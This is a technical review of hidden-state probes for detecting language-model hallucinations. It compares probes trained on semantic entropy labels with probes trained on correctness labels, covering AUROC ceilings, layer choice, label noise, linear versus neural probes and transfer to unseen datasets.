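Some low-entropy errors have more mundane causes. For a question about what encephalitis inflames, the system in one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although only "brain" is correct. Consistent refusals also count as low-entropy errors if the grader marks them wrong.

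### The ceiling on an entropy target

These disagreements limit how well a semantic entropy probe can detect errors, even if it learns its target perfectly. Suppose a model gives 400 wrong answers and 600 right ones, divided as follows:

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 300 | 120 |
| Low entropy | 100 | 480 |

A perfect predictor of the binary label gives all high-entropy questions one score and all low-entropy questions a lower one. The true-positive rate $t$ is the share of wrong answers with high entropy, here 300/400, or 0.75. The false-positive rate $f$ is the share of right answers with high entropy, here 120/600, or 0.20.

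AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one. The predictor orders a pair properly if the wrong answer has high entropy and the right one low, which happens in a share $t(1-f)$ of pairs. If both have high entropy or both have low entropy, the scores tie and the pair counts as half. Therefore

$$\text{AUROC} = t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\right] = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}.$$

In the example this is (1 + 0.75 − 0.20)/2, or 0.775. Counting the pairs gives the same result. Of the 240,000 pairs, 144,000 are in the right order, 12,000 are in the wrong order and 84,000 tie. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (144,000 + 42,000)/240,000.

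The ceiling is 0.775, which is 0.225 below 1. Wrong answers with low entropy account for 0.125 of that gap, and right answers with high entropy account for the other 0.10. If every wrong answer had high entropy, the ceiling would be 0.90.

A real probe's AUROC can be somewhat above or below 0.775 because the probe outputs a graded score, which breaks the ties. If it still scores every high-entropy question above every low-entropy one, but within each group ranks the wrong answer higher in 60% of the tied pairs, its AUROC rises to 0.81. This could happen if questions with an entropy of 2.3 are wrong more often than those with an entropy of 1.0, and the probe gives them higher scores. If it ranks the wrong answer higher in only 45% of the tied pairs, its AUROC falls to about 0.76.

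Some of a probe's mistakes about entropy help it detect wrong answers. It may give high scores to confidently wrong answers, despite their low-entropy labels, if their hidden states partly resemble those of high-entropy questions. The figure of 0.775 is therefore a strict limit for the binary label but only a rough one for a probe trained on it, although the training does not reward the probe for exceeding it.

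The same formula gives the ceiling for a correctness target, with grading errors replacing the mismatches between entropy and correctness. If the grader marks 95% of wrong answers and 10% of right answers as wrong, a perfect predictor of its labels scores (1 + 0.95 − 0.10)/2, or 0.925, when measured against actual correctness. Better grading can raise that ceiling. Better sampling and grouping can also raise the ceiling for entropy, but they can't remove the mismatches caused by errors the model makes consistently.

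### Zero-entropy answers from Qwen3-4B

Phillips and colleagues found many confidently wrong answers. They plotted Qwen3-4B's semantic entropy on TriviaQA against the scores of a correctness probe trained on labels from a language-model judge. The cluster of questions at zero entropy contained both right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy cannot rank the answers within that cluster because they all have the same value. The correctness probe gave them a wide range of scores, often rating the wrong answers as riskier.

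The plot shows that the hidden states contain information about errors that ten samples do not reveal. The paper gives no count of the answers in the cluster, so we cannot tell how common these errors are. Ten samples can also agree by chance, so the model might still vary its answer if sampled more times.

The paper also uses Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similarly the two methods rank TriviaQA questions by risk. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

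| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.34 |

Phillips and colleagues take these moderate correlations as a sign that the signals are complementary, and combine them for that reason. Noise would also lower the correlations, because ten samples give a rough estimate of entropy and the probe had only about 700 training questions. With only 150 test questions, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1. Qwen3-4B has the highest correlation of the four models even though Phillips and colleagues chose it to illustrate the zero-entropy problem, so a correlation over all questions is a poor measure of how many confidently wrong answers a model gives. The correlations also use entropy computed from sampled answers, not a semantic entropy probe's scores. Such a probe can give different scores to two questions with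 zero entropy, and its ranking may be closer to the correctness probe's or further from it.

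## Training both probes on equal terms

A fair comparison of the two targets changes only the label. Both probes should take the same hidden states as input, train on the same number of questions, use the same classifier with the same penalty on large weights, and get the same amount of tuning. Both should then be judged on how well their scores separate wrong answers from right ones. Kossen and colleagues meet most of these conditions, but they chose layers separately for each probe and filtered the training data of only one.

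### The shared setup

The experiments covered five language models. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) gave short answers, Llama-3-70B answered in sentences, and Llama-2-70B did both. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open, and the prompts contained no background passages, so the models had to answer from memory. Each probe had 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length ones.

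Both probes were logistic regressions from the scikit-learn software library, with its default L2 penalty, which grows with the sum of the squared weights. For the averaged results, Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five adjacent layers into one vector. This vector has 20,480 numbers for Llama-2-7B, about ten for every training example, and 40,960 for the 70B models answering in sentences, about 41 per example. With so many weights, the fitted probes depend heavily on the penalty.

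The same number of examples can require different resources for each probe, because each entropy label requires ten extra answers to a question, while each correctness label requires a reference answer and a grader. A team with plenty of computing power but no reference answers could therefore produce many more entropy labels than correctness labels, while a team with a large graded dataset could have many more correctness labels.

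The balance of the labels differs too. The experimenter can set the threshold between high and low entropy anywhere, but the model's accuracy fixes the ratio of right to wrong answers. Llama-3-70B answered 88.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, so 1,000 of its answers would include only about 115 errors for a correctness probe to learn from. On SQuAD, Llama-2-7B got only 23.5% right, so correct answers are scarce.

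The filtering, which removed questions with intermediate entropy, applied only to the semantic entropy probe for Llama-2-70B's sentence-length answers. It did not help the correctness probe, so each probe seems to have used the version of the data that worked better for it. If the 1,000 examples were counted before filtering, the semantic entropy probe learned from only about 750. Either way, the difference affects one of the six combinations of model and answer length.

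### Choosing the layers

For each probe, Kossen and colleagues picked the block of five layers with the highest average AUROC in-distribution. The blocks often differ:

| Model and answers | Layers in the model | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, short | 32 | 28–32 | 18–22 |
| Mistral-7B, short | 32 | 28–32 | 12–16 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 32 | 21–25 | 25–29 |
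| Llama-2-70B, short | 80 | 76–80 | 75–79 |
| Llama-2-70B, sentences | 80 | 74–78 | 76–80 |
| Llama-3-70B, sentences | 80 | 76–80 | 31–35 |

Choosing layers separately for each probe is defensible, because each target may be easiest to read at its own depth and both probes got the same search. But a difference between the probes could then come from the depth as well as the label. For example, if probes on middle layers depend more on their training dataset, Mistral's correctness probe would do badly on new datasets because it reads layers 12–16, and readers would wrongly attribute this to the correctness labels. Training both probes on each block of layers would separate the effect of depth from that of the label.

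This problem affects two parts of the results less. For Llama-2-70B, the two blocks share four of their five layers when answers are short and three when answers are a sentence long. For Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the paper also plots both probes' performance layer by layer. In these plots, the semantic entropy probe still usually does better on unseen datasets when both probes use the same layer.

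The search may also have made the in-distribution scores slightly too high. A model with 32 layers has 28 possible blocks, and the best of them will look good partly by luck if the same questions are used both to choose the block and to report its score. The paper doesn't mention using separate questions to choose the block. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, avoid this problem with nested cross-validation, which ranks the layers using only parts of the training data. Their correctness probes worked best near the middle of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at layers 12 to 18. That agrees with the blocks for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B in the table, but not with those for Phi-3 Mini or Llama-2-70B.

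Semantic entropy was generally easier to predict from later layers when answers were short. With sentence-length answers, the AUROC more often peaked in the middle layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers deal mainly with the next token, which in a sentence often depends on grammar rather than on whether the model is sure of its answer. Yet the semantic entropy probes for sentence-length answers read some of the last layers. One possible reason is that the layers were chosen by AUROC for detecting wrong answers rather than for predicting entropy. The paper does not specify which AUROC was used.

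For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, probes predicted semantic entropy consistently better from a layer's hidden states than from the outputs of its feed-forward block, which helps update the hidden state.

### Reading the state before or after the answer

The main comparisons between the two probes use the hidden state at the second-last token. A probe can also read the hidden state at the token before generation, but this saves computation only if the system declines to answer when the probe predicts a hallucination. For example, declining 200 of 1,000 questions avoids about a fifth of the generation, assuming answers of similar length. If the model writes every answer anyway, it computes both hidden states as it does so, and neither probe requires an extra run.

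Kossen and colleagues did not find clear evidence that probing the hidden state before the answer hurts correctness probes more than semantic entropy probes. One would expect it to, because the early hidden state cannot reflect the words the model goes on to choose, and semantic entropy does not depend on which answer follows. With short answers tested in-distribution, semantic entropy was slightly harder to predict before the answer than after it, and correctness probes performed similarly at both positions.

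Greedy decoding may be the reason, because it makes the prompt determine the answer. When the answer is only about 15 characters long, the hidden state that produces its first token may already contain most of the information a probe needs. When answers are sampled, an early correctness probe can at best estimate the share that will be wrong.

### Which target is easier to read

Kossen and colleagues found that probes could predict semantic entropy from hidden states in every combination of model and dataset they tested with short answers. At the second-last token, the probes distinguished high entropy from low with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95. In most cases, this was higher than a correctness probe's AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on the same model and dataset. They take the gap as support for their argument that a property of the model itself is easier to predict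 from hidden states, and suggest this may be why the semantic entropy probe transfers better to new datasets.

In a later experiment with a different setup, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*) also found that probes could predict semantic entropy. They had Qwen-1.5B answer each HotpotQA question 20 times by searching the web, grouped the final answers by meaning and labelled each question high or low in entropy. Probes predicted these labels better from later layers. The spread of answers was similar for questions that HotpotQA marks as easy, medium and hard, so the labels do not simply reflect how difficult people think a question is. They tested only one small model and did not train a correctness probe for comparison.

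None of this makes entropy the better target for detecting errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a perfect predictor of the high-or-low entropy label detected errors with an AUROC of 0.775. A correctness probe that reached 0.80 on accurate labels would detect errors better, even though it would be much worse at predicting its own target. A target that is easy to read from a hidden state is useful only to the extent that it correlates with errors. For example, a probe could presumably tell very easily whether a question contains the word "who", but that is a poor guide to whether the answer is wrong.

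Part of the gap may also come from grading errors, which can pull a correctness probe's measured AUROC towards 0.5. Entropy labels also contain errors, but some are predictable. If an entailment model regularly treats the same date in two formats as two different meanings, an entropy probe can learn to predict high entropy for questions about dates. This would raise its AUROC for entropy without making it better at finding wrong answers.

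Semantic entropy is an imperfect proxy for errors, but it can still produce a better detector than correctness if it is easier to learn, especially with only 1,000 or 2,000 training examples. Only a test of error detection can show whether that advantage outweighs the looser link to errors.

### Checking what the probe has learned

A probe can reach a high AUROC for entropy by detecting either the model's uncertainty or some feature of the question that happens to accompany it. Kossen and colleagues tried to distinguish these by changing the uncertainty while keeping the questions the same. They took a probe trained on short answers that Llama-2-7B gave without passages, then gave the model TriviaQA questions with a passage that made the answer easy to find. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy,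 which had clustered around 0.9, also fell. The probe's training data contained no prompts with passages, so it cannot have learned from that data that passages go with low entropy.

The starting accuracy of 26% conflicts with the paper's table of accuracies, which gives 64.8% for the same model and dataset with short answers. The paper does not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the passage experiment left out the worked examples, since its printed template shows none. Without them, models tend to give longer answers, which word-overlap grading often marks wrong. Longer answers could also have raised the entropy of 1.84. Correcting either figure probably wouldn't reverse the direction of the change, but it might alter its size.

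A more basic limitation is that the passage changed entropy and correctness together, so a probe that had learned to detect errors would have responded in the same way as one that had learned entropy. Kossen and colleagues don't report a test with a misleading passage, which could separate the two by making the model give the same wrong answer every time. A probe that tracks entropy should then predict low risk, while one that tracks correctness should predict high risk. The paper also doesn't report a test with an irrelevant passage, which would show whether any long text before the question lowers the probe's output.

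A probe could succeed on BioASQ by detecting yes-or-no questions, which usually have low entropy, rather than uncertainty itself. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many such questions, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that their probes on Llama-2-7B mainly detected these.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 questions shows how far this could go:

| | High entropy | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|
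| Yes-or-no questions | 30 | 270 |
| Other questions | 560 | 140 |

A classifier that gives every yes-or-no question a low score and every other question a high one gives high scores to 560 of the 590 high-entropy questions (95%) and 140 of the 410 low-entropy questions (34%). By the formula used earlier for the ceiling, its AUROC for predicting entropy is (1 + 0.95 − 0.34)/2, or about 0.80.

The same shortcut might help detect errors on BioASQ, because a guess is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question and rarely on an open one. A correctness probe could use it too. But the shortcut cannot separate right from wrong answers among the yes-or-no questions, and it is useless on a dataset that has none. Computing the AUROC separately for each type of question would show how much of the score comes from the shortcut.

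Lee and colleagues ran a comparable check on their correctness probes. Answer length alone gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, against more than 0.93 for the probes, so length could not account for the result. Probes trained on random labels had an AUROC of 0.50, the level expected by chance.

### Semantic entropy probes that are not

Some published scores for a "semantic entropy probe" are not evidence about training on semantic entropy. The clearest case is *OpenHalDet*, whose detector of that name is a logistic regression trained on correctness labels from GPT-4o mini. The benchmark's overview table lists the detector as trained on semantic entropy, but the implementation notes contradict this.

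Despite its name, the probe was trained on correct and incorrect answers, not on semantic entropy. Averaged over the question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, it has an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.625 for semantic entropy computed from five samples, which requires no training. This difference therefore doesn't show that a low-compute approximation of semantic entropy outperforms semantic entropy itself. Likewise, the probe's lower score of 0.648 with Qwen3-8B is not evidence that entropy is an unreliable target.

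Lee and colleagues also report scores for a last-layer probe labelled "SEP", although they write that their setting rules out a direct comparison with the original method. They had models read ready-made answers, and they describe no sampling from which to compute entropy, so this probe was most likely trained on correctness too. Readers may want to check which label the researchers used to train the probe behind any such score.

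### Linear and more complex probes

Logistic regression only adds up weighted inputs, so comparing linear probes would underestimate how well a target can be detected if the hidden states encode it in a more complicated way. Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence that this is not a problem, at least for correctness. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three datasets of factual and hallucinated answers, and read the hidden state at the last token. Logistic regression on the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.952. A small neural network scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and none of the twelve more elaborate designs they tried did better than logistic regression.

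They explain this by a "mean shift", the difference between the average hidden state of hallucinated answers and that of factual ones:

$$\delta = \mu_{\text{hallucinated}} - \mu_{\text{factual}}$$

Scoring each answer by how far its hidden state lies along $\delta$ gives an AUROC of 0.834. Removing that direction from the hidden states lowers the AUROC to 0.499. However, removing $\delta$ gives both classes the same average, and when the averages are equal, the best-fitting logistic regression has weights of zero. The regression would therefore fall to chance even if the hidden states still contained a nonlinear signal. The neural network's failure to do better is stronger evidence than this drop that the signal is linear.

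The rise from 0.834 to 0.952 shows that the other directions matter too. Suppose one number in the hidden state contains the signal plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The second number is useless alone, but subtracting it from the first leaves the signal. Logistic regression can learn this subtraction if it has enough data or a strong enough penalty to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training set.

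The regularization penalty made more difference than the architecture. Lee and colleagues compared scikit-learn's default penalty with one a thousand times stronger, and the average AUROC at the best layer rose from 0.935 to 0.957. Kossen and colleagues used the default for both probes, which may not suit both equally well. A probe with noisier labels generally needs a stronger penalty, so if correctness labels are noisier, the default could put the correctness probe at a disadvantage. Joining layers may also lower the AUROC. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a probe on three joined layers (early, middle and late) scored 0.870, while averaging the outputs of five separate single-layer probes gave 0.954. Kossen and colleagues joined five adjacent layers, which may have lowered the AUROC less.

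These results come from ready-made answers, not ones the models generated. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B on 817 TruthfulQA questions, the mean-shift direction learned from ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model generated itself, no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues also cite work by Liang and Wang in which neural networks outperformed linear probes at detecting token-level errors in free text.

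*OpenHalDet* does test answers that the models generated, and its misnamed probe allows a rough comparison. The benchmark also includes SAPLMA, the neural-network classifier of Azaria and Mitchell, trained on the same correctness labels. These are their average AUROCs on question answering:

| Model | Logistic regression ("Semantic Entropy Probe") | Neural network (SAPLMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.810 | 0.810 |
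| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.658 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.648 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.729 | 0.740 |

The neural network performs about as well as the logistic regression on one model and much better on two others. However, the two detectors use different features of the hidden states, and the notes on the logistic regression don't mention any tuning of its regularization penalty, so the gaps may have little to do with the logistic regression being linear.

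There is less evidence for the entropy target. Shi and colleagues trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on entropy labels, and both types of probe could predict the labels. Kossen and colleagues expect more complex probes to become worth trying with much larger training sets, which unlabelled questions would make possible.

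## Which probe detects errors better on familiar data

When the test questions come from the same dataset as the training questions, the correctness probe usually detects errors slightly better than the semantic entropy probe. The first published comparison was close to a tie. Later comparisons favour the correctness probe by an average of 0 to about 0.06 AUROC, depending on the dataset.

### A near tie in the first comparison

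Kossen and colleagues compared the probes on held-out questions from all four of their datasets. For each combination of model and answer length, they averaged the difference in AUROC across the datasets. A positive number favours the semantic entropy probe:

| Model and answers | Average difference (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, short | +2.8 | 1.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | +2.1 | 0.8 |
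| Llama-2-7B, short | −0.5 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | +1.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-70B, sentences | −1.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, sentences | −2.0 | 2.1 |

The six differences average +0.3. Each comes from only four datasets, so it would have to be about 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. None of them is, though Phi-3 Mini's comes closest at 2.6. Kossen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the probes perform similarly.

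The probes differed more on individual datasets than on average. For Llama-2-70B's sentence-length answers, a standard error of 7.5 points over four datasets means a standard deviation of 15 points, so each probe must have beaten the other by several points on at least one dataset. For Llama-2-7B, the correctness probe led on most layers and datasets, with NQ Open as the exception.

A tie is a good result for the semantic entropy probe, which is trained without reference answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that it may be the best unsupervised method for detecting hallucinations even on familiar data.

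### Four small models on three datasets

Phillips and colleagues ran a similar comparison with four newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave all four the same questions, 1,000 from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions rewritten to be answered without multiple-choice options. For each model, they split the questions into a training set (70%), a calibration set for choosing thresholds (15%) and a test set (15%), with the same proportion of correct answers in each.

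Both probes are logistic regressions on the hidden state at the last token before generation, with a penalty ten times stronger than scikit-learn's default. The layer for each probe was selected by cross-validation within the training questions. The test questions therefore played no part in the selection, which avoids one weakness of the earlier comparison. A language model graded the answers.

Each cell gives the AUROC of the semantic entropy probe, then that of the correctness probe:

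| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.723 / **0.813** | **0.697** / 0.669 | 0.626 / **0.642** |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.779 / **0.888** | 0.622 / **0.709** | 0.643 / **0.671** |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.748 / **0.752** | **0.776** / 0.746 | 0.634 / **0.755** |
| Ministral-8B | 0.729 / **0.750** | **0.798** / 0.759 | 0.539 / **0.569** |
| Mean | 0.745 / **0.801** | **0.723** / 0.721 | 0.610 / **0.659** |

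The correctness probe detects errors better than the semantic entropy probe in nine of the twelve pairs of model and dataset, and the three exceptions are all on BioASQ. It also leads in the same nine pairs when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the flagged answers are wrong.

The shortcut in BioASQ's yes-or-no questions may explain the exceptions, although a correctness probe can use it too, and the result is reversed for Qwen3-4B on the same questions.

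### What 150 test questions can show

Each AUROC in the table is based on about 150 test questions, sometimes with few right or few wrong answers among them. Gemma-3-4B got 17.3% of the MedicalQA questions right, which leaves about 26 right answers to compare with 124 wrong ones.

To estimate the uncertainty, Phillips and colleagues used the bootstrap: they repeatedly drew a new test set at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculated the AUROC each time. Over 200 rounds, the standard deviation was typically about 0.04 for each probe. If the two probes' errors were independent, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of

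$$\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.04^2} \approx 0.057,$$

and a gap would have to exceed about 0.11 to be two standard deviations from zero. The errors are probably not independent, because both probes face the same questions and an easy test set helps both. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.04 and the required gap to 0.08.

With each pair's own deviations, only Qwen3-4B's gap on TriviaQA passes under the stricter assumption. With a correlation of 0.5, Llama-3.2-3B's gap on TriviaQA also passes, and two of the correctness probe's other leads (Qwen3-4B on BioASQ and Gemma-3-4B on MedicalQA) are borderline. The semantic entropy probe's three leads on BioASQ, of 3 to 4 points, are too small to distinguish from noise. The bootstrap also omits the variation that would come from training the probes on a different set of 700 questions.

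The twelve pairs are more informative together than individually. If the probes were equally good, the correctness probe would win at least nine of twelve independent comparisons about 7% of the time. Its average lead is 3.4 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Both calculations overstate the evidence somewhat, because the four models were tested on the same questions and a quirk of one dataset can affect all of their results. The results favour the correctness probe but are not conclusive on their own.

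### A larger test with some of the same models

Most of the same researchers ran a larger comparison for *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*. They tested seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with 4,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions per dataset. They computed the entropy labels from 32 samples per question instead of ten. Both probes again read the hidden state before the answer. The larger test set reduces the bootstrap deviation of each AUROC to between 1.4 and 1.9 points.

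On TriviaQA, the correctness probe has a mean AUROC of 0.771 and the semantic entropy probe 0.759. The correctness probe leads for six of the seven models, but mostly by less than 3 points. Four of the models also appear in the smaller test, and their gaps changed considerably:

| Model | Correctness lead on TriviaQA, 150 test questions | Correctness lead on TriviaQA, 1,000 test questions |
|---|---|---|
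| Llama-3.2-3B | +9.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +10.9 | +1.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.4 | +4.6 |
| Ministral-8B | +2.1 | −3.1 |
| Mean | +5.6 | +1.1 |

Chance is probably not the only reason, since the two tests also differ in their training sets, samples and grading. Still, the correctness probe's mean score for these four models is lower in the larger test (0.765 against 0.801), even though the probe was trained on more than five times as many questions there, so the smaller test probably overstated its performance. Even Qwen3-4B's gap, the only one to pass the stricter check, nearly disappears in the larger test.

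The second dataset is MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, restricted to those that make sense without their multiple-choice options. The correctness probe's advantage is much clearer here, with a mean of 0.679 against 0.628 for the semantic entropy probe. It leads by 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B, 8.4 for Gemma-3-4B and 6.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each of these leads is more than two standard deviations, even if the errors are independent.

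The paper's own method, which predicts a whole distribution over meanings, detected errors less well than either probe on TriviaQA (0.708) and about as well as the semantic entropy probe on MMLU (0.623). These results give no sign that describing the spread of meanings in more detail improves detection, but the method also measures spread differently, using distances between answer vectors instead of groups of equivalent answers.

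### A comparison on unequal terms

Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ShED-HD*, report a wider gap for Llama-3.2-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. It answered in sentences, GPT-4o graded the answers, and both probes read the last layer at the second-last token. The scores are macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for detecting wrong answers and another for detecting right ones:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe |
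|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.605 | 0.677 |
| TriviaQA | 0.645 | 0.703 |
| Jeopardy questions | 0.656 | 0.698 |

Unlike AUROC, macro-F1 depends on the threshold for calling an answer wrong, which puts the semantic entropy probe at a disadvantage. Suppose 200 of 300 answers are wrong, and a probe ranks every wrong answer above every right one but flags only the top 150. Its AUROC is 1, but its macro-F1 is 0.83 because it labels 50 wrong answers as right. A semantic entropy probe is prone to this error because the share of answers above the natural threshold for high entropy need not match the model's error rate, whereas a correctness probe learns the error rate from its labels.

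The training labels may also have been unequal, because the researchers sampled only three answers to each training question. Entropy from three answers can take only three values: 0 if all agree, 0.64 if one differs, and 1.10 if all differ. The same answers can supply three separate correctness labels. The paper also gives the wrong names for several authors in its reference list, including Kossen and Farquhar, so its other details call for some caution. Its result points in the same direction as the other recent tests, but the size of the gap deserves little weight.

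### Why the correctness probe should win, and why by so little

A correctness probe is trained to predict the same thing it is tested on, whether an answer is correct. With unlimited accurate labels and a flexible enough classifier, it would learn $P(\text{wrong} \mid h)$, the probability that an answer with hidden state $h$ is wrong. No other score computed from the same hidden state, including a semantic entropy probe's, could have a higher AUROC, because a different ranking would sometimes place an answer above one that is more likely to be wrong.

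It can match it even if many of its labels disagree with correctness. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 75% of wrong answers and 20% of right answers had high entropy, so the two kinds of label disagreed on 220 answers. Suppose these percentages are the same whatever the hidden state. The ideal semantic entropy probe would then learn

$$P(\text{high} \mid h) = 0.75\,P(\text{wrong} \mid h) + 0.20\,[1 - P(\text{wrong} \mid h)] = 0.20 + 0.55\,P(\text{wrong} \mid h).$$

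An answer with a 90% chance of being wrong would score 0.695, and one with a 10% chance would score 0.255. Because the scores rise with the probability of error, they rank answers in the same order as the ideal correctness probe and give the same AUROC. The disagreements act as random noise, which more training data can average out.

The correctness probe gains a lasting advantage only if the hidden states can be used to predict where the disagreements occur. On a topic full of popular misconceptions, for example, the model might be wrong 90% of the time, with high entropy on only 10% of its wrong answers. If 20% of its right answers still have high entropy, the ideal semantic entropy probe gives this topic a score of 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1, or 0.11. It would therefore rank these answers as safer than the ones with a 10% chance of being wrong, while a correctness probe that recognises the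 topic would rank them as riskier.

The correctness probe's lead should therefore be largest on datasets with many confidently wrong answers. TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, is an extreme case. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy computed from five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.58 there, while correctness probes had between 0.77 and 0.92. Average entropy was low for both right answers (0.060) and wrong answers (0.115), so a probe that learned to predict it would have little information about errors.

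MMLU, where many questions call for reasoning, seems to fall between TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. This agrees with *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli and colleagues, 2024), which compared methods on six datasets and six models. Probes did well mainly on mathematical reasoning and truthfulness, while methods that sample several answers had a clear advantage only on knowledge questions. On trivia, a model that doesn't know the answer tends to guess differently each time, so a probe learns much the same thing from entropy labels as from correctness labels.

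Real probes also perform well below the ideal. Semantic entropy is easier to predict than correctness, and with so few training questions, that advantage could offset its weaker link to errors.

The grading method may also have hurt the correctness probe in the experiments of Kossen and colleagues. They graded short answers by word overlap, and the semantic entropy probe did better in three of the four short-answer settings. They graded sentence-length answers with GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the correctness probe did slightly better in both settings. The later comparisons all used language-model judges and mostly favour the correctness probe. Word-overlap errors in the correctness probe's training labels could explain this pattern, but the models, answer lengths and training sets also differ. Retraining the short-answer correctness probes on labels from a better grader would test this explanation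 directly.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Few direct comparisons use models with more than 8 billion parameters. The main evidence comes from the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models that Kossen and colleagues tested, where neither probe was clearly better, so it is uncertain whether the correctness probe's small lead persists in larger models. The lead might grow if larger models make a greater share of their errors confidently.

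The available results for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, concern correctness probes. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports an in-distribution AUROC above 0.9 for a probe on a 32-billion-parameter model, tested on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Probes on larger models generally did better, and probes trained on mathematics did better than those trained on logic problems. When the researchers searched over classifier designs, many of the best probes were linear.

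These scores show that a correctness probe can work well on a reasoning model, but not whether a semantic entropy probe would do worse. Generating labels for that comparison would take a lot of compute, because the model produces long reasoning for each sampled answer. Grouping the answers would be easy, since every AIME answer is a whole number.

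## Which probe holds up on unseen datasets

In the most direct published comparison, the semantic entropy probe outperformed the correctness probe by an average of about 7 AUROC points on datasets not used for training. Correctness probes did much better in a later comparison, but its semantic entropy probe seems to have done so badly that something other than the training label may be responsible. Correctness probes also often transferred poorly in several other studies, though most of those studies did not test a semantic entropy probe.

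### A consistent lead for semantic entropy

When Kossen and colleagues tested both probes on unseen datasets, the semantic entropy probe detected errors better in all six combinations of model and answer length. The table gives its average lead over the four test datasets, in AUROC points, and how much larger that lead is than on familiar data:

| Model and answers | Lead on unseen datasets | Standard error | Increase over familiar data |
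|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, short | 10.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 9.9 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, short | 7.7 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 7.9 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Llama-2-70B, sentences | 2.2 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, sentences | 6.2 | 1.9 | 8.2 |

The leads average 7.4 points, compared with 0.3 on familiar data. Four of the six are more than 3.2 standard errors from zero, the threshold for significance used earlier. The standard errors are probably somewhat too small, because the same trained probes contribute to the scores on several test datasets. But the lead grows by a similar amount in five of the six combinations, which would be surprising if the growth were mostly noise.

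The lead was particularly large on BioASQ, the dataset with many yes-or-no questions, but BioASQ does not account for most of the average. Removing one of four values can lower their average by at most about one standard error, because a value far from the rest raises the standard error as well as the average. Without BioASQ, the lead would still be at least about 6.4 points for Llama-2-7B and 7.0 for Mistral-7B. The smallest possible lead is 1.8 points, for Llama-2-70B's sentence-length answers.

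### One training dataset or three

The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of how the researchers trained these probes. In the main text, they train each probe on one dataset and test it on the other three. An appendix gives the same procedure for the tables and bar charts, and adds that each test dataset's score is the average over three probes, each trained on one of the other datasets. But the captions of the layer-by-layer plots for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B describe probes trained on every dataset except the one tested. The descriptions could both be correct if the plots come from a separate experiment, but the main text cites the Llama-2-7B plot as the result of training on one dataset.

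The difference matters because a subject that is easy for the model in one dataset may be hard in another. Training on several datasets should therefore make subject a less useful shortcut and help the correctness probe transfer. A developer with several labelled datasets would presumably train on all of them, and may see smaller leads than those in the table, which come from single-dataset training if the appendix is right.

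If the captions are also right, the plots are evidence that the semantic entropy probe still performs better after training on three datasets. Otherwise, the paper doesn't test mixed training. Running both procedures on the saved hidden states would show whether the captions are right and would take little computation.

### Two explanations for the lead

Kossen and colleagues' first explanation is that semantic entropy is easier to predict from hidden states than correctness because it is a property of the model, and that correctness labels can also be unreliable. But a probe that learns its target easily on familiar data may still fail on other datasets. For example, a probe could predict entropy on BioASQ by recognising yes-or-no questions, which would not help it on TriviaQA.

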